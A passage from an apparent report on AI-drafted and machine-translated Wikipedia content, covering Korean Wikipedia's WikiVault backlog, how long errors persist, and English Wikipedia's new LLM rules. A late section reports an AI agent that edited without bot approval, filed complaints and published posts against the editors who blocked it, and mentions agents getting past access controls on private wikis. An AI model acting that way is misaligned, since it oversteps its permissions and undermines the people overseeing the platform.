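Song and colleagues counted WikiVault's share of activity on Korean Wikipedia from 1 May 2025 to 23 February 2026:

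| Measure | Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | WikiVault's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 49,080 | 55 | 0.1% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| New pages | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Text added, in millions of bytes | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

Over 299 days, this comes to about 25 new WikiVault pages a day. Only about 20 people used the tool in an average month, so each created roughly 38 pages a month on average. Nearly 80% of users had made more than 1,000 edits before they first tried WikiVault.

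The number of edits doesn't reflect most of the reviewing work. An average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes of text and code, compared with about 400 for other edits. A patroller can read a typical change in seconds, but a WikiVault edit may be an entire article with dozens of citations. Reviewing 25 new pages a day would take 25 hours of work daily, even at a quick pace of one hour per page. OKA's paid translators spent about nine hours translating and checking each article.

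An administrator said in an interview that 3,366 articles remained in Korean Wikipedia's category for unreviewed translations. That equals about 132 days of WikiVault's output, but the category predates WikiVault and also includes other translations. Even if all 3,366 had come from WikiVault, they would be 44% of the pages people created with it. The other 56% would have left the category after review or never entered it.

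If reviewers had started with no backlog, falling behind by about 11 articles a day over the same period would have been enough to create one of that size. Another interviewee said editors had expected WikiVault to add to the backlog, but not on this scale.

### What users meant by review

The notice requires users to review a translation but leaves them to decide what that involves, and an administrator told the researchers that "everyone has different standards for reviewing translated articles". One user compared the English article, WikiVault's Korean version and a separate Google Translate version before deciding how to revise. Another said of the translations, "I usually just publish them right away", and put the review on a personal list for later.

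The user who compared three versions had been editing for less than a year, and the one who published first had more than ten years' experience. Two people can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that experienced editors check more. Experience may help editors recognise a bad translation without making them more likely to look for one.

Several users judged how much review a draft needed partly by the quality of its Korean. One editor thought WikiVault's translations were hard to tell from their own work and needed little checking, and on tired days would just review the output and post it. Another found that the sentences didn't fit together and rewrote a good deal. Both approaches may leave a well-written but false statement in place.

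Checking the sources was less common, or at least harder. One interviewee generally didn't question the references in English articles, because English Wikipedia's editors were "well trained in evaluating sources". Another checked the references that were free online but found books often hard to get in Korea. Of the rest, this interviewee said, "Ultimately, you have to trust it." This trust is understandable but somewhat too generous, given how many unsupported claims Walden and colleagues found in English biographies.

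Some users also had to adapt text that was accurate. English articles may call an athlete "one of the world's best" if a source does, but one administrator considered this a breach of Korean Wikipedia's neutrality policy even with a source. The same administrator corrected Central Asian names that English Wikipedia had spelled in a Russian way. Others added background that English-speaking readers wouldn't need. This work requires knowledge of the subject and of Korean Wikipedia's customs, so additional reviewers who could only read both languages could not do all of it.

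The administrator had also noticed that, since the tool arrived, more editors were treating English Wikipedia's style and infoboxes as entirely correct. If that observation is right, volume may affect both the time reviewers have and the standard they apply.

### What happened to the articles afterwards

Song and colleagues compared articles edited with WikiVault to similar articles that nobody had edited with it, because interviews with ten users can't show how much follow-up the articles received.

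For articles that already existed, they formed 1,767 pairs. Both articles in a pair dated from the same month, and either both or neither had an English counterpart when they were created. They were also similar in topic, and in length, readership and editing activity over the previous four weeks. The researchers then measured how the gap between the two articles changed after one of them received a WikiVault edit. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for any constant difference between the groups and for changes that affected both. The table shows the increase in the chance that a person edited the article, or removed text from it, in each later week:

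| Week after the WikiVault edit | Any edit by a person | Any removal of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.2 points | +5.4 points |
| 2 | +3.1 points | +1.7 points |
| 3 | +1.9 points | +1.8 points |
| 4 | +1.1 points, not significant | +0.6 points, not significant |

Before their WikiVault edits, only about 2% of these articles received an edit in any given week, so the first week's increase was large. Still, about nine in ten received no edit from anyone in the week after the WikiVault edit. Editors may have made corrections within the first few days, but the comparison can't separate those corrections from the WikiVault edit itself.

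New articles had no earlier activity to compare, so Song and colleagues paired 4,360 WikiVault articles with others from the same week and broad topic that also had an English counterpart, and followed them for 12 weeks. WikiVault articles were about 2 percentage points less likely to be edited in the week after their creation week, and later differences were small and inconsistent. But people removed text from WikiVault articles more often at the start, by 13.6 points in the creation week and 2 points in the next.

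This early trimming may be a sign of review, since someone who publishes first and checks afterwards would make cuts soon after publishing. It may also reflect length, because WikiVault articles were 68% longer than the others and had more to cut. The researchers counted edits by anyone except bots, so the figures don't show whether the drafter or someone else made them.

Another weakness of the comparison for new articles is that the researchers matched articles but not their authors. WikiVault's users were mostly veteran editors, so others may have left their articles alone because they trusted the people who wrote them, regardless of the tool used.

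The study measured editing activity, not accuracy. A removal might take out a mistranslation, a broken template or a good sentence. An article that nobody edits may be correct, or nobody may have read it closely. The research plan on Wikipedia's WikiVault page included whether the tool affected sourcing quality and whether people reverted its edits more often, but the published study answers neither question. Its figures therefore can't give a residual error rate for WikiVault, and the table is compatible with either a high or a low one.

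### What readers and editors gained

WikiVault produced a lot of material that Korean readers would otherwise have had to read in English. Its new articles were still 65% longer than comparable ones after 12 weeks, so most of the extra text survived. Existing articles were on average 9 times as long as their matched counterparts in the week of the edit, allowing for earlier differences, and 2.6 times as long four weeks later. The study doesn't explain this drop, and the small increase in the share of articles losing text seems unlikely to account for it.

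Existing articles also drew more readers. In the week of a WikiVault edit, they received 1.4 times as many views as their counterparts, again allowing for earlier differences. By the fourth week they received about twice as many, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.8 times. This may be because longer articles rank better in searches, but editors may also choose subjects that are about to attract attention, such as a new film, and matching on past readership can't rule that out. New articles had about 30% more views than comparable ones for two weeks, but then lost that advantage and had only about half as many by weeks 11 and 12.

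Song and colleagues also report that pages edited with WikiVault received 36.6% of all views. This figure can mislead because it includes popular older articles to which someone added a translated section. It is also based on a total of 8.8 million views, or about 30,000 a day, which seems low for an entire language edition.

In interviews, editors described how WikiVault had helped them. One translated an article after intending to for two decades. Another said that an article with hundreds of references had been practically impossible to translate by hand. A newcomer thought they might have given up if they had needed to learn Wikipedia's code without the tool. An administrator used it to repair existing articles that broke basic rules, so it reduced some maintenance work, though it also created some.

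Editors had worried that Korean Wikipedia would become a mirror of the English one. They organised an event to write about local subjects, and one editor travelled to the old cities of Gongju and Buyeo to take photographs and collect material. Song and colleagues found no overall decline in the text people added to articles without an English counterpart. The editors' efforts may be part of the reason, so the finding doesn't show that local writing would have held up without them.

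### A category, a team and a daily limit

Korean Wikipedia's editors first tried to absorb the extra work. They already had a category for unreviewed translations and had held group events to repair machine-translated articles when there were fewer of them. They created a separate subcategory for WikiVault's translations and formed a team to work through it. In the queue equation, the subcategory makes the backlog visible and the team adds reviews, but neither reduces the number of new drafts.

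The backlog persisted, and the community began discussing on its main forum how fast people could publish. One interviewee, who thought the tool's benefits were obvious by then, feared "a more extreme proposal to ban AI altogether". To prevent this, the interviewee proposed limiting each user's daily translations and letting administrators restrict people who abused the tool. The change was technically simple, but editors debated it as a question of policy. On 23 February 2026, they limited how many times a day each user could call WikiVault.

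Song and colleagues don't report the size of the limit, and their data end on the day it began, so the study can't show whether it worked. The most articles that people can publish in a day is the limit multiplied by the number of users active that day. About 10 to 20 people used WikiVault in a typical week. If 15 of them worked on the same day with a limit of five articles each, they could still publish 75, three times the earlier average. Only a very low limit would force the average down. A higher one would mainly stop one person from publishing dozens of articles at once, which may still be worth doing because such a batch can overwhelm a small team.

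A limit on calls may also restrict careful editors more than careless ones. One interviewee liked to work through an unfamiliar subject one piece at a time. If each piece counts as a call, this editor would reach the limit sooner than someone who translated a whole article at once and published it unread.

Limiting each user's *unreviewed* articles would fit the problem better. If the limit were ten, the 55 users could never have more than 550 articles awaiting review, and anyone who reached ten would have to get some reviewed before publishing more. It would be hard to decide who confirms the reviews. If drafters can confirm their own, those in a hurry will do so without reading the articles, and if they can't, a second person has to do every review.

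### English Wikipedia's queues

English Wikipedia keeps more of its review queue away from readers than Korean Wikipedia does. Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation lets editors keep a raw machine translation only in their own user pages or as a draft, with a label that lists it as needing review. A backlog of these drafts is mostly a problem for their authors. On Korean Wikipedia, people can publish first, so many unreviewed translations are already live and can mislead readers while they await review.

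The size of the English draft queue depends heavily on how hard reviewers work. Wikipedia's bot-compiled list, *User:SDZeroBot/Pending AfC submissions*, showed 2,494 drafts waiting, including some submitted in March 2025. Fewer than 500 were waiting in early June 2025, after a backlog drive, but the number then began to rise again, according to Samwalton9-WMF's task page. *WikiProject Articles for creation/July 2021 Backlog Drive* (2021) records that an earlier drive started with over four thousand drafts and cleared them all within a month. Drives like these can clear a backlog, but it will return if reviewers still normally review fewer drafts than people submit.

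English reviewers seem to have roughly kept up in 2025, since reviews and submissions rose by similar percentages. Samwalton9-WMF had suspected that the additional drafts would be poor and perhaps machine-written, which should have lowered the acceptance rate. Instead, acceptances and refusals rose by about the same proportion. This is mildly reassuring, although the rate could also have held steady because reviewers were more lenient with worse drafts.

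During the November 2023 drive, the acceptance rate rose from about 16% to about 31%. Reviewers said that people are more enthusiastic during drives about reviewing long or complicated drafts, including good ones that have waited for a while. That is plausible, but tired reviewers who wanted to empty the queue would produce the same rise. The organisers of the 2021 drive scheduled two more weeks for re-reviews, and results from such checks would help distinguish the two explanations.

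Wikify's sample of 1,009 drafts from late 2025 provides a little evidence that heavy workloads don't make reviewers more lenient. The 11 busiest reviewers approved 23% of the drafts they handled, compared with 27% across the sample. Reviewers raised concerns about AI in about 160 drafts (16%), and 13 of the drafts they eventually approved had such a flag. If the two counts cover the same drafts, reviewers approved about 8% of flagged drafts and 31% of the others. Many of the flagged drafts probably had other faults, such as subjects that didn't merit an article.

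The queue of new articles that are already live but not yet reviewed has shrunk in at least one subject area. A bot-compiled list on Wikipedia (2025) showed 1,091 unreviewed science and technology articles on 20 December 2025, with the first on the list dating from February. Wikipedia's later list showed 603 on 25 March 2026. Some of the fall may be due to deletions rather than careful review, because an article also leaves the list when an administrator deletes it, and English Wikipedia's newer rules make deletion quicker for some machine-drafted pages.

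These queues also leave out the time that editors spend dealing with the people who submit such text. The Signpost's *Discussion report* (2025) describes a large increase in disputes involving language models, with misuse or alleged misuse featuring in a significant proportion of conduct disputes on the administrators' incident noticeboard. *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025) reports that blocks related to language models also increased that year. Nobody seems to have published a count of cases on the separate AI noticeboard. The nearest substitute is the 1,801 warning tags in Morgenstern and colleagues' data that cite that noticeboard, but one case there can concern a single article or hundreds of edits by one person, so the number of tags is a poor measure of the hours involved.

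## How long errors stay after publication

Readers can still correct a faulty draft that gets past these queues. The traditional argument for open editing is that a reviewer sees a page once, but readers keep arriving for years, and only one of them has to notice a mistake and fix it.

How well this works depends on how many readers would fix the error. If they act independently, then:

average wait in days = 1 / (readers per day × share of readers who would fix the error)

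Suppose an article has 50 readers a day. If one reader in 10,000 would fix a mistake, the mistake will last about 200 days on average. If only one in a million would, it will last about 55 years. Any attentive reader can spot an insult, but few will look up the local history to check whether the county widened a small-town bridge "after a flood".

### False claims planted as a test

In late 2007, P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, tested how quickly editors remove small falsehoods from Wikipedia. For *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), he added invented details to articles about philosophers and watched them for 48 hours. He claimed, for example, that Kant's poetry circulated among friends in manuscript and that the Vienna Circle played a card game called Whistenschaft.

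Magnus's raw data, published as *Fibs in Wikipedia*, list 36 false claims. During the 48-hour test, editors removed 15 of them (42%), marked 3 as needing a citation and left 18 alone. Fourteen of the removals and one of the citation tags came in the first eight hours. This suggests that most corrections came from people watching recent changes, not from readers who happened on the claims later.

Some editors who found one false claim then looked for others by the same person. One editor removed three, and another, who mostly did vandal patrol, removed a different three. According to *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008), Magnus had tried to make his edits hard to connect, but vandal patrollers still fixed 20–25% of the claims.

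Such tracing may explain why an earlier test had a better result. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes how Alexander Halavais, a professor, planted subtle errors, including a claim that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar. Editors removed all of them within three hours.

Absurd claims did not always attract attention. Editors took nearly eight hours to remove a story about Hegel running naked through a foyer, and did not remove one claiming that J.M.E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. A claim that David Hume wrestled with local sportsmen was still in place after the 48 hours. An editor who had come to the article to undo vandalism tagged it a few hours later.

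Magnus (2023) repeated the study in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although Wikipedia and its community had changed. In a blog post about the repeat study, *It took me years to write it* (2023), he suggested that the early panic about Wikipedia had mostly faded without anyone resolving it.

Neither of Magnus's experiments involved LLM text. The 2007 claims seem to have had no footnotes, which gave patrollers an easy reason to remove them. The editor who deleted a claim about Michel Foucault's paintings sent Magnus an automated warning about adding content without a reliable source. LLM-drafted sentences often come with footnotes, so patrollers would probably catch fewer than 42% of similar falsehoods if an LLM drafted them with footnotes.

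### Citations to retracted papers

Two days is too short to show what happens to errors that patrollers miss. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed one kind of problem for years, the citation of retracted scientific papers in English Wikipedia articles. A journal retracts a paper when it formally withdraws it because of error, misconduct or some other serious fault.

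Researchers found 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction, and another 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. Of these 845 problematic citations, 278 (about a third) were still uncorrected in October 2024.

The researchers measured the time to correction from the day when a paper was both retracted and cited. Their method allows for citations that were still uncorrected when the study ended. The median was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, but it varied greatly by field:

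| Field | Citations | Median time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days |

The table leaves out 83 citations that editors corrected before the official retraction.

These delays may overstate the harm to readers. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the article's text. They did not count notices in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot marks retracted papers. The bot had flagged 59% of the citations in the table at some point, so a reader who checked the footnote might have seen a warning much earlier. Also, only about half of the citations were to papers retracted for fraud or unreliable results, and a paper retracted for another reason, such as plagiarism, may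 still have accurate findings.

The study also found no significant association between the number of people who had edited an article and how quickly someone corrected the citation. Editors corrected citations at about 2.3 times the rate after RetractionBot had flagged them, and they corrected citations to free papers faster than citations to paywalled ones. These associations don't prove cause, but they suggest that drawing editors' attention to a faulty source matters more than how many people edit the article.

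In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Laura Kurek, a researcher not involved in the study, said that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right", though she called the median delay substantial. She added that fewer than 0.1% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites have been retracted. Shi replied that this figure is low because retractions are rare. Shi is right as far as delay is concerned, because even a rare problem can take years to fix.

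#### Why unsupported claims are more like these than like vandalism

Patrollers remove most bad edits in the first few hours, and they can recognise most vandalism from the edit itself. But when a sentence cites a retracted paper, the evidence of a problem is outside the article, as it was with "after a flood", so patrollers have little reason to act.

Unsupported claims may last even longer than citations of retracted papers. A bot can find retractions in a public database, but there is no such list of sentences that go beyond their sources. However, unsupported claims are easier to catch by reading the source, because an old copy of a retracted paper will still support the claim that cites it.

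Nobody seems to have measured how long unsupported machine-drafted claims stay published. Wiki Education found many of its faulty student articles long after publication, and only because staff went looking for them.

### Old errors in featured articles

Open editing should work best on featured articles. Only about 0.1% of English Wikipedia's articles have this grade, and editors review them for accuracy before awarding it. One of them appears on the main page each day, which brings more scrutiny.

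Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, told ChatGPT to "find at least one error" in each day's featured article for 31 days from 5 October 2025. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) judged that 28 of the 31 articles contained an actual error. Of the 56 errors suggested by the model, GPT-5, 18 went unconfirmed.

Some of the errors had been in articles for years. The article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, had given the wrong number of floors in its summary box since an apparent act of vandalism in 2020. The article on the Gunpowder Plot had confused the sheriff of Worcestershire with the sheriff of Worcester for almost 16 years. In one extra test on German Wikipedia, Bayer found two figures, each wrong by a factor of 1,000, that had been there for more than 11 years and had remained after the article's featured review.

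Other errors were recent. A week before an article on a snooker tournament reached the main page, a copyedit changed "foul shots" to "four snookers", apparently because the editor misread "foul" as "four".

The 90% figure should be treated with caution. Bayer was the only judge, and another editor, Wehwalt, argued that the statement about the British fourpence coin that Bayer counted as an error was correct. If that article is counted as error-free, the result falls to 27 of 31, or 87%. Wehwalt also complained that Bayer's correction added a doubt that was not in the source. Other editors objected that main page articles are not a random sample of featured articles, since schedulers choose them for variety and many were recently promoted.

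The prompt also assumed that every article had an error, which may have made the model more likely to report one. For example, it wrongly reported that a source did not support the sales figure for the video game *Terraria*. ChatGPT could search the web, but one editor pointed out that it could not help with claims that require reading a book.

Bayer considered most of the errors serious, but many of those he lists seem small. One caption said "Bustington" instead of Burlington, and a conversion gave 5 miles as 10 kilometres. An article with hundreds of statements can contain one such mistake and still be very accurate, so the test is weak evidence that featured articles are unreliable. Because the page histories show when people added the errors, the test is good evidence that individual errors can remain for years in articles that get attention.

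Old errors like these can exist even if editors remove most bad edits quickly. Suppose people add 365 errors a year that last one day each, and one error a year that lasts ten years. After a decade, the encyclopedia will contain, on an average day, one short-lived error and ten long-lived ones. About 90% of the errors readers can find will then be long-lived, even though more than 99% of the errors people add disappear within a day.

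### Why reverts undercount errors

Reverts are a convenient measure of bad edits because page histories record them, but like the flags on OKA's translations, they count only the errors that somebody noticed. Every claim in Magnus's first experiment was false, and editors removed 42% of them within 48 hours. A measure of accuracy based on reverts would have counted the other 58% as correct. Waiting longer helps only if someone eventually checks, and a third of the problematic citations in Shi and colleagues' study were still uncorrected when it ended.

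Editors often correct errors without reverting the edit that introduced them. Of the 567 retracted citations that editors had dealt with, 103 were still in the article with a warning beside them. Bayer fixed many of the errors by rewriting a few words, sometimes years after the faulty edit. A study that counted only reverts of the original edit would miss these corrections.

Editors sometimes revert accurate text because it has no source or because they dislike it, so the revert rate is not a reliable minimum for the error rate either. But for polite, plausible text with footnotes, missed errors are probably a much larger problem than mistaken reverts.

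### Language editions with few reviewers

Published errors last especially long in articles that few people can read and judge. If an article has one reader a day and one reader in 10,000 would fix a given mistake, the mistake will stay for about 27 years on average.

MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes what long-lasting errors can lead to. Kenneth Wehr took over the management of Greenlandic Wikipedia around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it, because he thought the edition had no chance of surviving otherwise. In 2025, Wikimedia's language committee agreed to close it at his request.

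Other small editions have similar problems. Volunteers working in four African languages told MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Some of these may be accurate, but models have much less text to learn from in these languages than in English or Korean. Machine translations into them are therefore likely to need more correction, and fewer people are available to do it.

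In a language edition with few editors, a small group can also gain control and let misinformation persist, according to earlier research cited by Shi and colleagues. An outsider who speaks the language may then find it hard to correct even an obvious error.

### How surviving errors spread

The longer an error stays in Wikipedia, the more likely people and software are to copy it. Search engines display text from its articles, and Semnani and colleagues note that developers use the encyclopedia to train LLMs, to supply passages that chatbots read before answering, and to provide the correct answers in tests of AI systems. Correcting the article does not correct these copies, and a model that learned a false statement in training may still output it long after an editor has removed it.

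Long-lasting errors in Wikipedia predate AI-drafted edits. In 2008, a student edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. According to Wikipedia's article on its own reliability, the invented name stayed for six years and spread to websites, newspapers and books. An editor who checked the name after it spread would have found several sources that repeated the error.

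Semnani and colleagues measured a newer way that errors spread, from Wikipedia into collections used to test software. They found that contradictions in Wikipedia affected 7.3% of the examples in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checking software, and 4.0% of those in AmbigQA, a collection of questions and answers. The share of examples with a wrong answer may be lower, since the statement that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. Still, developers who use these collections may sometimes penalise a system for a correct answer.

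Copied errors can also make later checks less useful. In Bayer's test, ChatGPT sometimes cited other Wikipedia articles as evidence, including three when it argued about the location of Manchester United's stadium. A chatbot could similarly cite a translated article as confirmation of the original, even if the translation had copied the original's error.

The risk is greater in small languages, where Wikipedia can make up a large part of the online text. Developers may train a model on poor machine translations from Wikipedia, and people may then use that model to produce more poor translations. This is the "doom spiral" in the title of MIT Technology Review's report.

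## Rules that limit machine drafting or shift the burden of proof

Errors stay in Wikipedia for years largely because checking a cited sentence takes much longer than generating one. A community can't do much to shorten the time it takes to read a source, but it can restrict what people draft with a model and decide who has to check the sources. Under Wikipedia's ordinary rules, much of the checking falls to whoever doubts the text, because an editor who removes a footnoted sentence has to name a specific fault in it.

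A proposed large language model policy for English Wikipedia would have required editors who used a model to check its output by hand, including the references, and to disclose which model they had used. Other editors could have removed text that broke these rules without discussing it first. The proposal never won enough support. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), the administrator Chaotic Enby (Ilyas Lebleu) said contributors agreed that a change was needed but found the proposals too vague or too rigid.

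Since August 2025, editors have instead adopted a series of rules, each covering cases that the earlier ones missed.

### Deleting unreviewed pages quickly

The August 2025 rule, known as speedy deletion criterion G15, lets administrators delete some machine-written pages without the usual week-long discussion. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, a November 2025 summary of Wikipedia's AI rules, it covers pages that only an LLM could plausibly have written and that evidently had no reasonable human review.

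The evidence must appear on the page itself. 404 Media reported two kinds when editors adopted the rule. One is text meant for the drafter, such as an opening like "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a remark about when the model's training ended. Anyone who had read the page would have deleted such a line, so it is good evidence that a model wrote the page and that nobody checked it. The other is a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or is unrelated to the subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science. 林 reports that by October 2026, odd technical markup left over from a chatbot also counted.

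Neither one bad citation nor a detector's score, however high, is enough by itself to justify deleting a page. The page's creator can object by pressing a button on the deletion notice and giving reasons on the discussion page. After a deletion, they can ask the administrator to reconsider, or they can request a formal review.

These limits protect people who wrote their own text, but they also make the rule easy to avoid. A drafter who deletes the chatbot's greeting and checks that the sources exist will usually avoid it, even if none of the sources supports the sentence that cites it. G15 would probably have covered few of the flagged articles in Wiki Education's audit, since most of them cited real sources.

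### From new articles to all article text

On 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025), Wikipedia editors promoted a second, very short rule to guideline status. The guideline, on writing articles with large language models (LLMs), told editors not to use LLMs "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", and a later version included the summary "Don't do it." The rule didn't prohibit adding a machine-written paragraph to an existing article, and editors could still argue about whether "from scratch" covered a draft that a model had expanded from notes. According to Adair, many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

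A new guideline replaced the earlier one on 20 March 2026. It prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite content in new or existing articles. 404 Media quotes an explanation for the change, which was that more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs and that "editors were being overwhelmed".

The guideline has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after review, provided the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia if they know that language well enough.

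404 Media reported the vote as 40 to 2, while other accounts put it at 44 to 2. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* and Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* also give 40 to 2, but both relied on 404 Media's report. Adair describes a discussion among more than 40 editors, which fits either count. Support was overwhelming by either count, but the participants were only about 0.1% of the roughly 37,000 people who make more than five edits to English Wikipedia in a month, and many of the others may not know that the rule exists.

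A reviewer who applies the ban has to show only that a model wrote a paragraph, and no longer that the paragraph is wrong. This is much easier when the drafter admits it or has left a chatbot's greeting in the text. Otherwise, authorship can be harder to prove than an error, since anyone with the book can check whether a sentence matches its source, but who wrote the sentence often remains a matter of opinion. The ban's exceptions make this harder still, because an editor whose paragraph sounds like ChatGPT may truthfully answer that they wrote it and had a model tidy the grammar. According to 林, editors also need evidence beyond writing style before they can impose sanctions.

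### Presumptive removal

Neither speedy deletion nor the ban makes it much quicker to clean up after someone who added machine-written paragraphs to hundreds of articles before anybody noticed. For these cases, editors adopted a further guideline, Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, which lets them assume that a person's edits break the rules without checking each one. It works like this:

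1. Editors establish that the person has a history of AI use. The person must also meet one of four conditions: administrators have blocked them for AI use, at least from part of the site; they are inactive; they have disclosed their AI use and agreed to a cleanup; or editors at a noticeboard have agreed that presumptive removal is appropriate.
2. If a block is still in force, editors wait until the person has had time to appeal, usually about a week. They may not start while an appeal or discussion of the block is under way.
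3. They work out when the person began using AI, and select the edits that match the very likely machine-written ones in timing and pattern.
4. They revert those edits in existing articles without reviewing them individually.
5. If the person is the only significant contributor to an article, they place a deletion notice on it. If the notice is still there after five days, an administrator who was not involved checks that the case meets the requirements and deletes the article.

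An editor who removes text should use the edit summary to link to the guideline and to a discussion justifying the removal, and to invite any editor to take responsibility for the text and restore it.

The guideline describes edits from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as very unlikely to be AI-generated, so they would not meet the third step and are in practice exempt. Someone who has edited since 2010 and began pasting in chatbot text in 2024 should therefore keep their edits from the first fourteen years.

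The second of the four conditions is broad, because "inactive" means having made no more than five edits to articles in the past 30 days. Most people who edit English Wikipedia in a given month make no more than that, so their real protection is the requirement for a discussion and a matching pattern of edits.

#### Who has to read the source

Any editor can reverse a presumptive removal, but must first review all of the restored content and its sources closely. This includes checking that the sources are reliable and support the text, that the material deserves a place in the article, and that it doesn't copy anyone's wording. The editor is also responsible for getting agreement to include it. An editor can have a deleted article restored on the same terms, except that the checking must be done shortly afterwards. Editors who repeatedly restore text that breaks the rules are likely to face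 sanctions.

Suppose a blocked editor had added the sentence about the small-town bridge that the county widened "after a flood". Presumptive removal shifts the job of checking the local history from whoever doubts the flood to whoever wants the sentence restored. Wiki Education applies a similar principle when its staff remove flagged text and ask the participant for supporting passages. But a blocked or inactive editor may not be available to answer, so under the guideline the work falls to any volunteer who cares enough about the text to do it.

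Presumptive deletion is also harder to stop for good, because editors can propose it several times for the same article. Under Wikipedia's ordinary process for uncontested deletions, they can propose an article only once, so removing the notice ends the matter unless someone starts a full discussion.

#### When it is worth removing text unchecked

The obvious cost is that some of the removed text was sound. Whether the saving justifies this depends on how much of it was. If checking an addition takes *c* hours and a share *s* of the additions is sound, then:

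hours of checking per sound addition saved = c / s

Suppose a blocked editor left 200 additions that would each take an hour to check. If 20 are sound, reviewers would spend ten hours for each one they kept, and writing new text from good sources would probably be quicker. If 140 are sound, they would spend less than an hour and a half for each one, and removing everything would waste a lot of usable work. Leaving the text up during the 200 hours of checking would also expose readers to the unsound additions.

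The guideline requires editors to establish that a model very likely wrote the edits, not to estimate *s*. Checking ten randomly chosen additions before removing the rest would take about a day and would usually distinguish these two cases.

#### When editors adopted it and how much they use it

The guideline dates from 2026. Editors probably adopted it after the March ban, since its opening sentence relies on a general prohibition of generated text and the November 2025 summary of AI rules does not list it. There seems to be no published count of how often editors have used it. Someone could make one from the public edit history, because the edit summaries for these removals are supposed to link to the guideline. The same search could show how many removals other editors later reversed, though few reversals might only mean that nobody had time to check the text.

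### The agent that had no approval

An older rule requiring approval for bots was enough to stop TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that edited English Wikipedia in March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, ran the account and that the agent researched and wrote new articles by itself. A volunteer, SecretSpectre, noticed signs of AI writing in one of its entries. When questioned, the agent replied that it was an AI and had no approval to run as a bot, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Lebleu then blocked it.

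The agent also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, and published blog posts about its treatment. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* reports that in a 12 March post, the agent accepted that the block was in line with Wikipedia's policies. In another passage, quoted by the news site ForkLog, it complained that editors had questioned whether it was real enough to choose its own subjects, although its edits included verifiable sources.

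Editors had not yet adopted the March guideline, and the stated reason for the block was that the agent was running unapproved bot scripts. The block didn't depend on the quality of those sources, so nobody had to check the agent's articles claim by claim before stopping it, which saved a lot of work.

Editors approve a bot's task rather than each of its edits. The operator explains what the bot will do, and if editors allow it, the bot can make thousands of changes that no person reads. This works well for narrow, repetitive jobs such as fixing links. If a bot makes no mistakes in a trial of 50 edits, its error rate is probably below 6%, because a bot with a 6% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes. In 2002, a program called rambot created whole articles on American towns, but it used census data and a single format, so an editor who checked the data and the format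 had checked most of what mattered.

The calculation assumes that later edits will resemble those in the trial. An agent that writes about a bridge one day and a philosopher the next uses different sources each time, so 50 good articles are weaker evidence that the fifty-first will be good. Even if editors had approved TomWikiAssist, someone would still have needed to check each of its articles.

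The approval rule also works only if editors know that an account is automated. ForkLog quotes Lebleu as saying editors were lucky that this agent operated openly, since others have reasons to hide what they are. The Wikimedia Foundation has since had trouble with uninvited agents. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* is about sites closed to the public, not encyclopedia articles, but a system that bypasses access controls won't apply for bot approval either.

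### Rules in other languages

Each language edition makes its own rules. German Wikipedia banned LLM-generated articles in February 2026, with exceptions that include machine translation, and the English edition extended its own ban a month later. Almost two-thirds of participants supported the German ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Support on the English edition was about 95%. The German ban may be easier to enforce because an experienced editor already has to approve a newcomer's change before most readers see it.

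The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* contrasts the German ban with the English edition's preference for removing bad text case by case, a difference that largely disappeared in March. It also contrasts the ban with the Wikimedia Foundation's AI strategy for 2025–2028. The foundation wants to keep poor machine text out too, but it presents AI as a way to help editors do research, find errors and fight vandalism. These aims are compatible because software can look for errors without writing article text.

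Korean Wikipedia is more permissive. Its editors can publish whole articles made with WikiVault, though the community has set a daily limit on the tool. Chinese Wikipedia's volunteers were still organising their response in autumn 2026. 林 reports that their AI cleanup page, created on 29 September, was only a placeholder, and that a related project for maintaining machine-generated content was still in planning.

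Differences between editions create a gap in English Wikipedia's ban on model-written articles. A model can draft an article on a more permissive edition, and a translator can then bring it into English under the exception for translations. The translator is supposed to check the original article's sources. If they compare only the two articles, text that English Wikipedia's editors meant to exclude will enter looking like an ordinary translation.

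### Objections to the rules

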